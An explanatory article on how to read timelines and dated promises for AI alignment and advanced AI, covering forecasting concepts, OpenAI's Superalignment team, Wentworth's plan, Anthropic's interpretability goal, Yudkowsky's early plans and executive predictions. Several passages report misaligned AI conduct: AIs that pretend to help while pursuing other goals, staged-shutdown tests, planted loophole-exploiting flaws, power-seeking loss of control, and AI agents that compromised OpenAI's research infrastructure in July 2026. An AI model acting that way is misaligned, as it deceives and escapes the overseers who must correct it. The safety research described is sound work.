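# Timelines for solving AI alignment and the credibility of near-term promises about advanced AI

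## What a timeline for alignment or advanced AI claims

A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when an AI milestone will arrive. Researchers and companies give dates for two milestones in particular, building AI that matches or exceeds people and making such AI safe to use. Making it safe is a large part of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. That last condition matters most, because people can correct a system only where they can see what it got wrong.

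Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Both terms are so loose that two people who expect the same future can give different years for "AGI", so forecasters have tried to define narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose terms many others have adopted. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI company reaches the Automated Coder milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group uses "AGI" to mean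 a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

These milestones need not arrive together. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive during 2027, but they gave only a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Other people date the consequences of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the first large effects on the physical world and a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

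### What "solving alignment" can mean

"Solved" is a looser word still, and people who date the solution of alignment may have any of four things in mind.

The least demanding claim is that today's models behave well, and by that standard models improved in 2025. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, describes the measure that he and his colleagues at Anthropic trust most. One AI agent tries to draw a model into misbehaving, for instance by staging an imminent shutdown, and a second AI judges the transcript. The Claude model that Anthropic released in November 2025 did much better than those it released in May, though Leike calls the measure very imperfect. Hubinger (2025), also at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but he is very worried about later ones. People can still read what current models do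 and see whether it is wrong, which may not be true of later models.

A second meaning is that an AI can do alignment research at least as well as a human expert (an "automated alignment researcher") and that people have reason to trust it. These two conditions could be met years apart. Leike, who then co-led alignment work at OpenAI, told Filan (2023) in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP that he would want AI to take over 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, because only then would output rise a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Someone who set the threshold for ability at 80% would name an earlier year. To trust the AI, developers must be able to distinguish one that wants to help from one that pretends to help while pursuing something else.

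Third, "solved" can mean that researchers know how to align a system vastly smarter than people with some chosen set of human values, even if no such system exists yet. Leike and Hubinger both mean this core technical problem when they call alignment unsolved. Their present methods depend on people recognising a bad answer, and a much smarter system could give answers whose faults nobody can find.

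The fourth meaning is an outcome. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He considers alignment solved once people have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and have avoided a "loss of control", in which AIs seeking power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended become the dominant actors on the planet. His definition does not require permanent safety, safe methods for every more powerful successor, or AIs that completely share human values. One company could solve alignment in this sense while another company's rogue system was already loose. Carlsmith adds that people could also avoid failure without solving the problem, either by not building superintelligent agents or by using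 them only for a narrow range of safe tasks.

One researcher can honestly give a different timeline for each meaning of "alignment". In 2023 Leike told Filan that he wanted to have the automated researcher mostly done in about three years and the core problem solved in four. By January 2026 he considered today's models much better aligned, the automated researcher "in sight" and the alignment of superintelligence unsolved. Quoting any one of these statements as Leike's timeline for alignment would be accurate but may still mislead. In *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, the blogger plex (2026) complains that people have moved from using the word for the hardest of these problems towards using it for the easiest, partly because work on products makes money and gives quick feedback, and advises readers to ask which problem a speaker means.

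Some disagreement would remain even with better vocabulary. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects current strategies to be enough because developers can fail many times and learn from it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told the same outlet that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. They disagree about whether success with today's models carries over to superintelligence, and any date for solving the core problem assumes an answer to that question.

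A few writers would rather drop the word "solving". *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares hoping for a solution to waiting for a paper titled "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". If that is right, it makes no sense to give a date for solving alignment once and for all, but a date for Carlsmith's outcome could still make sense because he does not require it to be permanent.

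### Forecasts, targets and promises

"Alignment by 2027" may be a forecast (what someone expects), a target (what someone aims at) or a promise (what someone commits to deliver). A missed forecast counts against the forecaster's judgement, a missed target may only mean that somebody aimed high, and someone who breaks a promise owes an explanation. The four years Leike set for OpenAI's Superalignment programme were a target. He told Filan that he chose the figure because it was ambitious, felt achievable and would still leave something usable if AI progressed very fast. Only the second reason bears on how long the problem takes.

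Forecasts often come with a condition that people leave out when they repeat the forecast. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when they gave their dates. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, similarly told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year "if we do not slow".

To turn that conditional forecast into an overall one, a reader has to estimate how likely a slowdown is. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of full speed is 60%, and that a slowdown would cut the chance of superintelligence within the year to 5%. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 22%. Two people who agree about the technology can still give very different overall forecasts if only one of them expects governments or companies to slow development. If development does slow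 and superintelligence doesn't arrive that year, the conditional forecast remains untested.

### Median and mode

Even a forecast without conditions is a spread of probability over many years, and a single date can summarise it in more than one way. The median is the date with even odds of arrival before or after it. The mode is the single most likely date. Take an invented forecaster who spreads her probability like this:

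| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 10% | 58% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 78% |
| After 2035, or never | 22% | 100% |

Her mode is 2027, the only year to which she gives as much as 20%. Her median is early 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The distribution is right-skewed because the milestone cannot arrive before today but may take decades, and the long tail of late years makes the median later than the mode. She can call 2027 the most likely year and still think it 80% likely that the milestone will not arrive that year.

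*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known AI forecast of recent years. It tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the medians for AGI at publication were 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. The story kept the earlier year partly because 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, Lifland told Filan (2026) in episode *50* of AXRP.

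Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer figures based on medians and reported the difference as a delay. The same comparison in the table above would produce an apparent delay of three years, even though the forecast has not changed. The authors' medians had moved later by then, but this comparison could not have shown it.

Medians can also exaggerate how far apart two people are. The AI researcher Ege Erdil has a median of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027. But in the debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the two compared their probabilities that an intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that feeds on itself, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and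 that either probability justified a serious plan.

### Which comes first

A date for solving alignment matters relative to the date someone builds superintelligence. If researchers learn how to align superintelligence in 2045 and nobody builds it until 2050, the long wait does no harm in this respect. Learning how in 2029 sounds like better news, but it would be a year too late if a company built superintelligence in 2028.

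In *The Problem*, a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's views, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding. Someone who finds that far too gloomy can still care whether alignment is solved before superintelligence is built, if they think a mistake in a superintelligent system might be impossible to correct.

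Even if the median date for alignment is slightly earlier than the median for superintelligence, superintelligence could still come first. If alignment is equally likely to come in 2028, 2030 or 2032, and superintelligence in 2029, 2031 or 2033, the median for alignment is a year earlier. But superintelligence comes first in three of the nine equally likely combinations (2029 before 2030, 2029 before 2032, and 2031 before 2032), which is a one-in-three chance.

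The sum wrongly treats the two dates as independent. The usual plan is to have AI do much of the alignment research, so the solution can't come before capable AI, which also brings superintelligence closer. Leike told Filan in 2023 that if AI progress turned out slow, the alignment work might take longer "but for the best reasons", because the problem would also be less urgent. In 2026 he worried that as AI automates more research, there might not be much time left to work out how to align superintelligence. Hubinger makes the related point that an automated researcher could need more time to find the answers than companies locked in a race can spare.

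Christiano, who gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at full speed, told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control one. He said the hope is that AIs will find the answer during the intelligence explosion itself. For the hopeful ending of their scenario, the *AI 2027* team tried to write a version in which a pause of two or three months was not enough to solve alignment, and Lifland told Filan that they had trouble producing anything realistic. Their difficulty is evidence more of how they see international politics than of how hard alignment is, but it also shows how little room for delay they thought there was.

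All this concerns the core technical problem. But Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment includes building superintelligence, so nobody can solve alignment in his sense before superintelligence exists. Someone who uses his definition and expects a solution only after superintelligence arrives is not necessarily predicting disaster.

### Judging a claim before its date

Most of these dates are in the future, so readers have to judge the claims before they can see whether they came true. It helps to ask whether anyone can check the claim, whether its author has shown the basis for it, how well calibrated the author's past predictions have been, and what the author gains from being believed.

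Checking a timeline requires a precise definition of what is predicted and, ideally, interim predictions to test. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author had to make that prediction precise enough to prove true or false before giving it a chance of about 6%, and wished the company had also made predictions for the years before 2027. The more a claim about alignment matters, the harder it is to check. Developers can measure how today's models behave, but a flaw in an alignment method for superintelligence might show up only in work that nobody can evaluate.

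Lifland and colleagues show the basis for their forecast by listing each method they used next to its result. Extending one recent trend gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, while extending companies' own reports of how much AI speeds up their staff gives mid-2028. A reader who distrusts those reports can set that estimate aside and consider the rest, which would be impossible if the forecast gave only a year.

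Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen, so judging one person's calibration takes many forecasts. Few people in this field have a long forecasting record, but some have begun to score their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had predicted faster progress than occurred, though this comparison doesn't measure their calibration. No one has a track record of forecasting the alignment of superintelligence.

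A company raising money gains from predicting that AGI is near, and a group campaigning for a pause can gain from the same prediction. Such a motive is a reason to want an outside check, though it does not make the claim false. Leike thought his own team at OpenAI was badly placed to audit the company "because it's so easy to convince yourself" of what you have an incentive to believe. A claim can be more credible when it goes against the interests of those making it. Leike and Hubinger were both at Anthropic, which would gain from news that alignment was nearly finished, when they wrote that the hard part was still unsolved. But people who work on alignment also have an interest in there being work left to do.

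## Alignment programmes that set themselves a date

A few people who work on alignment have set dates for their own work, and some of those dates are now old enough to compare with what happened. In the best-known case, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a team called Superalignment on 5 July 2023. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and co-founder, led the team. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem.

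OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success. Its definition of solving the problem included convincing the wider machine-learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that it had been solved.

### How OpenAI planned to use four years

The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, run it on a vast amount of computing power and have it finish working out how to align superintelligence. To trust this AI, the team needed a better training method than the usual one for chatbots, which relied on people to pick the answer they preferred from several.

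OpenAI proposed using AI assistants to help people judge work they cannot judge unaided. For example, someone who could never find every bug in a long program can often confirm a bug that an assistant points out. Another line of work concerned tasks that nobody checks. Leike described to Filan experiments in which researchers count a problem as easy if a small model gets it right, then look for ways to make a large model do well on the hard problems too. The team also planned to test its methods by training some models to deceive people on harmless tasks and seeing whether it could catch them.

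Leike also told Filan that the team aimed to know by mid-2025 which techniques would make the automated researcher trustworthy, so that mostly engineering remained, and to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026. That left one year for aligning superintelligence itself, which Leike expected to need methods quite different from anything his team was doing. He hoped for some kind of mathematical guarantee, but he did not know what the methods would look like and doubted that anyone did. The last year of the plan therefore depended on how fast an AI that did not yet exist could work. The team had tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on alignment research and found it "just not very useful".

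In August 2023 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked Leike a listener's question about whether four years was roughly when he expected AGI. Leike said that nobody knew how much time there was, and that four years was a middle ground between that uncertainty and an ambitious deadline he thought the team could still meet. Wiblin suggested this was a kind of best case, and Leike replied that a lot of things can be done in four years. He had told Filan that he had grown much more optimistic over the previous two years because he saw many good ideas that researchers only had to try and measure. These are good reasons to start quickly, but none of them is based on how long similar research has taken.

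Leike accepted that OpenAI was accountable for the goal and would have to tell the public if it missed.

### The promise of computing power

The team had about 20 people in July 2023, and Leike thought it unlikely to grow beyond a hundred within the four years. The plan was to run AI systems that would do alignment research, so the main resource would be computing power. Leike explained that the power "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. He thought a fifth of this might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. OpenAI later added $10 million in *Superalignment Fast Grants* for technical research on the safety of superhuman AI.

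The promise was less definite than it sounded because OpenAI had fixed the amount at 20% of the computing power it had in July 2023, and its total was growing. If the total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of it. Another of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its other research much more. Leike answered that people should compare the promise with earlier investment in alignment, and that by this standard it was far more than a threefold increase.

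OpenAI also did not specify when it would provide the computing power. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power ...* (2024), Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* quoted a source who said that nobody told the team how the 20% would be calculated. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1 or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little until the middle of 2026 and still kept its promise.

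Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. Researchers could ask for extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly budgets for computing power, but these sources said that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests, even though the team was far below its promised share. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike had just written in public that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The refused requests make it hard to believe the possible defence that most of the computing power was due later, or that other teams' work counted towards the 20%, although Leike had told Wiblin that the computing power was meant for the problem and not for his team in particular.

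Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Five of them said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

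In May 2024 Sutskever left the company, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than eleven months into its forty-eight-month schedule, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The team had published some research by then, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that a lack of computing power had kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. TIME later described the team as the most ambitious of OpenAI's three safety teams.

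Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out an approach based on rigorous testing and close feedback. Kahn read this as a shift towards testing the models OpenAI was then developing, and away from theoretical work on making later, more powerful ones safe. Testing current models is a different problem from the one OpenAI had promised to solve by mid-2027.

On the day of the announcement, NMorrison (2023) posted a question about the original goal on Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events. The question is whether OpenAI will announce a solution by 30 June 2027. The forecast was 1% in September 2025, with 215 people taking part, and still 1% in June 2026, with 218. This is weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because forecasters also know that the team no longer exists. A related question is about the share of alignment experts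 who will consider the techniques of 2029 sufficient. That forecast fell from about 41% to about 20% between the same two dates, though fewer than 40 people had answered it.

The team ended before its first milestone, so nobody can tell whether four years would have been enough with the promised resources. Leike moved to Anthropic, and about eighteen months before the original four-year deadline he still called the core problem unsolved.

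### John Wentworth's yearly updates

The researcher John Wentworth has stayed with one plan for much longer and has published an update on it at the end of every year, so readers can see how his estimates change. In *The Plan* (2021), he gave himself a better than even chance of solving alignment before AGI "kills us all". What he called his gut estimate put the median for AGI 10 to 15 years away.

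That range was the time he thought he had, not the time he expected the work to take. A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he disclosed that he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, judging by his sense of the rate of progress, with three for the core theory and five for making the theory work in practice. He had kept his public odds modest to allow for unpleasant surprises and the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar projects have. He made a similar allowance in case AGI turned out to be close. He expected to need less than 12 months to put together the best solution he could from whatever he understood by then, but allowed 18 to 24.

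Wentworth based his plan on the view that researchers do not yet understand agents (systems that pursue goals) well enough to know what aligning one requires. He could not say, for example, whether a bacterium has goals, or how to tell whether one agent is trying to help another. He argued that without such answers, trial and error would not get far, just as improving gliders would never get anyone to the Moon.

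Most of his work concerns abstraction, which a box of gas can illustrate. Each collision between the gas's many molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving, so an observer soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. The observer can still use the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box to help predict how the gas will behave. This is true whether the observer is a person, an alien or a superintelligence, because it follows from the physics of the gas. If many human concepts are natural in this way, an AI should form them too. Researchers could then find those concepts inside the AI, choose a good one and make it the AI's goal.

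Wentworth anticipated the objection that 10 to 15 years was far too little, given how slowly earlier theoretical work on agents had gone. He replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had done much of that work, had asked slightly wrong questions. He also predicted that within about five years alignment researchers would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools, which he called a paradigm, and that progress would then speed up. He described this prediction as "load-bearing" and said it came from eyeballing the current rate of progress and from a gut feeling. He was confident that he would have a workable paradigm himself, but less sure that others would adopt it.

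A year later the prediction seemed to be coming true. Wentworth saw two other prominent theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, working on roughly the same problem as he was. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, had grown quickly, and its researchers seemed to be approaching that problem through experiments. He gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He now put AGI 9 to 14 years away, in the same calendar years as before, and lowered his estimate of the remaining work from eight years to seven.

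In the 2022 update, Wentworth also reported that theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slightly slower. He pointed this out as a warning sign, since it can mean a theory is losing touch with reality. He and a colleague had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, and had basically failed. A more limited attempt in a network that generates images had worked quite well.

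By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would find a paradigm soon, and he put the chance of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%". He and David Lorell, who had joined him, had spent three or four months trying to build an image editor from their theory. It did not work well and taught them little, and they came to regard it as a major mistake. But when a reader asked whether moving from theory to practice had been harder than he expected, Wentworth said it had been about as hard as he thought. His prediction about other people had failed. Interpretability researchers had mostly settled on studying language models, which he also considered a mistake.

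After the failed prediction, Wentworth and Lorell estimated in 2024 that they would have to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth then thought AGI was most likely about ten years away, which roughly implies that 30 to 40 years of work remained at their current pace. Two years earlier he had expected seven. These figures measure different things, since in 2022 he was counting on a whole field to help and in 2024 he assumed that he and a few others would do more of the work themselves. Still, his main guess for when AGI would arrive had hardly moved, so most of the change came from the amount of work each of them faced. He did not think the gap was hopeless, because he estimated that working with Lorell had already tripled his productivity and thought another gain of that size was plausible.

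In 2024 Wentworth also considered a shorter timeline. If the new reasoning models could soon improve themselves without human help, only two or three years might remain, and any good outcome would probably mean leaving much of the alignment research to AI. He thought it more likely that those models were overhyped and that an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, would follow within about a year, but no such collapse occurred.

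*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gave neither new odds nor a new date. He wrote that the theory he and Lorell had developed was a first foothold, and that they now needed to find the next one but did not know what it would look like. Readers asked how his timelines had changed, and one argued that he was making little progress for someone who had thought himself within a factor of four of being on track. Another doubted that there was a single theory to complete, and compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. If that is right, the plan has no natural end, and no estimate of the work remaining could be correct.

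### Detecting most problems in a model by 2027

Anthropic has set a date for interpretability, the field that Wentworth had hoped would unite alignment research. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Gülen (2025) described this goal accurately, but the article's headline, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, greatly overstated it. Anthropic could reach its goal without understanding much of what happens inside a model, just as a doctor can detect most cases of a disease without understanding everything about the body.

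Amodei's confidence came from recent progress. An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers whose meaning nobody wrote down. Most artificial neurons turned out to respond to many unrelated things, rather than to one concept each as researchers had hoped. A technique called a sparse autoencoder addressed this by finding combinations of neurons that match recognisable ideas. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these combinations, called features, in one medium-sized model. Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the company had found perhaps 3% of them.

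Researchers had also begun to trace circuits, in which one feature triggers another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the idea of a capital to activate one for Austin. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, but researchers had found only a small number, mostly by hand.

The closest thing to a trial of the 2027 goal was an exercise in which one group at Anthropic secretly gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other groups tried to identify it. Several succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help people find a flaw, but not that they are reliable or that the groups needed them.

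In the same essay Amodei gave a second, later date. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, like an MRI scan for AI. Unlike this forecast, the 2027 date is a target, and for something less complete. He considered the work urgent because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he found it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing of how they work. Anthropic was putting more into its own interpretability research and investing in start-ups, and Amodei wanted other companies to do more too. He also hoped that limits on selling advanced chips to China would give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to make interpretability work.

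As of early December 2026, the target is not yet due. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins, which is less than four weeks away, or before it ends. A bigger difficulty is that Amodei did not say how to measure success. To know that a tool detects most of a model's problems, people have to know how many problems there are, including those they have missed. Planting flaws is one way round this. If one team hid a hundred different flaws in a set of models and another team found eighty of them with interpretability tools, the detection rate would be 80%. But planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in training, especially if the model has learned to hide the latter. Leike told Filan in 2023 that one of his greatest worries was that nobody would know how well aligned AI systems were, while companies lost money for every week they waited. This worried him more than the possibility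 that the systems would be badly aligned.

### The Singularity Institute's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people to warn of human extinction from AI, set dates long before any of these programmes. In a message of 1 January 2000, he announced a plan to reach the Singularity, with a target of 2010 if work began soon. By the Singularity he meant the creation of intelligence greater than human. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he wrote that 2005 would be better.

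These were dates for building AI, and Yudkowsky had not yet made aligning it a separate task with its own schedule. He wanted to create a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a person and keep redesigning itself until it was clever enough to decide what to do next. He wanted to escape the danger of nanotechnology, which he thought was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, so he worked backwards from the time when he feared it might become deadly. He chose 2010 as the date by which he thought AI probably had to arrive, and said it was not the most likely date for success.

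Yudkowsky proposed a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, that would begin with one or two full-time developers and might grow to a couple of dozen people. He hoped that volunteer programmers and a new AI industry would do most of the work, and that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the funding. He admitted that an institute of the size he expected might be too small to succeed by 2005 or 2010.

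The institute opened in July 2000. By 1 September, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan as obsolete. He had become more optimistic, and now thought a private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources and without first creating an industry. Until 2006 the institute's official purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and it changed that wording in 2007.

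Yudkowsky also made forecasts, which are easy to confuse with his targets. In January 2002 another member of a mailing list asked him about a prediction of 2006, which he did not remember making, and said Yudkowsky had given a range of 2008 to 2025 a year earlier. *Re: When Singularity?* (2002), his reply, gave 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later explained that the narrower range had been his real guess, and that he had widened it at both ends until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it. The Singularity had not happened by the end of 2020. Some people have since taken 2005 as his prediction, though it was only his preferred target and the earliest year in the wider range.

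Yudkowsky has disavowed his early work, asking readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or before as the work of a different person with the same name. That includes the plan and its 2010 target, but not the forecast he made in January 2002. The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns against building superintelligence, whereas in 2000 Yudkowsky was afraid it would arrive too late.

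### Comparing the four programmes

| Programme | Goal and date | Basis for the date | Resources | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 | Solve the core technical problem by mid-2027 | An ambitious deadline that the team thought it could meet | 20 to 25 people; a promised 20% of computing power, of which the team got far less | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
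| Wentworth's plan, 2021 | Solve alignment before AGI, with a median of 2031 to 2036; private estimate about 2029 | His sense of the rate of progress, and a shared paradigm by about 2026 | Wentworth, later with Lorell | Work continues; he gave up on a shared paradigm and put his odds below 50% in 2024 |
| Anthropic's interpretability goal, 2025 | Detect most model problems by 2027 | Recent progress, and the chance of very powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 | Anthropic's own researchers, and investments in start-ups | Not yet due, with no agreed measure of success |
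| Yudkowsky's plan, 2000 | Build self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably 2005 | The need to be ahead of nanotechnology | One or two developers at first, then perhaps a couple of dozen | Largely abandoned within a year; both dates passed |

Nobody can estimate a success rate for alignment deadlines from these four cases. All four are well known because their goals were large. A team that gave itself eighteen months for a modest piece of alignment research and finished on time would have attracted much less attention. The cases are also not fully independent. Leike went from the first programme to the company that runs the third. Wentworth defined his approach partly in opposition to the work of Yudkowsky's institute, and a conversation with Yudkowsky in 2022 changed his mind about what an early AI should aim for.

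The cases are also poor evidence about how long alignment takes, since no team has completed its plan with the people and computing power it expected. It is equally hard to tell whether the dates helped. Leike wanted a deadline partly to create urgency, and it may have helped him recruit people and secure the promise of computing power. Testing this would require comparing his team with a similar one that had no deadline, but OpenAI had only one Superalignment team.

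## Promises by company leaders about advanced AI

In 2023, Jan Leike described a plan under which OpenAI would mostly finish building an automated alignment researcher by the middle of 2026. The company now aims to have an automated AI researcher of any kind by March 2028. It expects such a system to be able to do safety and alignment research too, so the 2028 target is indirectly also a target for handing over alignment work to AI.

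Many of the best-known predicted dates for advanced AI come from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, xAI founder Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Journalists repeat bold predictions more often than cautious ones, so the famous predictions alone cannot show how often executives in general are right. Counting the less famous predictions these leaders made on the same occasions reduces this bias a little, and some of those came true. Judging a dated prediction fairly also requires a test that both believers and doubters would have accepted when the prediction was made.

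### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. This was when he first announced the goal, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Altman repeated both dates the next day in a post reproduced by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. He called them internal goals, said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and added, "We may totally fail at this goal". He thought the public should know about the goals anyway because the possible effects were so large.

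The dates were partly a substitute for a date for AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that when Altman was asked when AGI would happen, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that he would rather aim for an automated researcher and define that. This was sensible, since it is easier to check whether a system can do research than whether it counts as AGI. But Altman's post did not define an intern. According to Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, OpenAI described the 2028 system as one that could autonomously deliver "larger research projects". That description leaves open how large the projects must be and how often the system must succeed.

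On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its first goal, an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a research intern as AI that can handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still chooses the problem, specifies the task and steers the work.

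Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI. By mid-August, AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher by AI use used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. These figures don't measure the quality of the research, and an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI also notes that its computing power had grown a great deal, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

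The company's figures on completed tasks are more directly relevant to the claim. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition allows for some help, which human interns also need, but it refers to a few days of work, while these tasks would take a person at most one day.

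Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. In a fairer test, outside researchers could have given the system and human interns twenty well-specified problems that each took someone at OpenAI two or three days, then judged the answers without knowing which were the system's. OpenAI's announcement includes no such comparison and does not mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs. OpenAI met its goal on time by its own definition, but nobody can yet say whether it would have met a stricter one. To its credit, the company published the intervention figure even though the figure weakens its case.

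OpenAI kept the March 2028 date and reported "strong progress" towards it, but the date is conditional. The company writes that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that it will slow or stop development if it cannot make a system sufficiently safe. In July 2026, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it put further security restrictions on its Astra models. Over the following week, the computing power used for experiments of this kind on Astra fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the drop. A safety measure can therefore slow work on one model without slowing the whole programme as much.

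### Dario Amodei and 90% of the code

Amodei made his most quoted prediction on 10 March 2025 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said the world was not far from AI writing 90% of the code and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which meant between 10 June and 10 September 2025. He also said that in twelve months, or by March 2026, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code.

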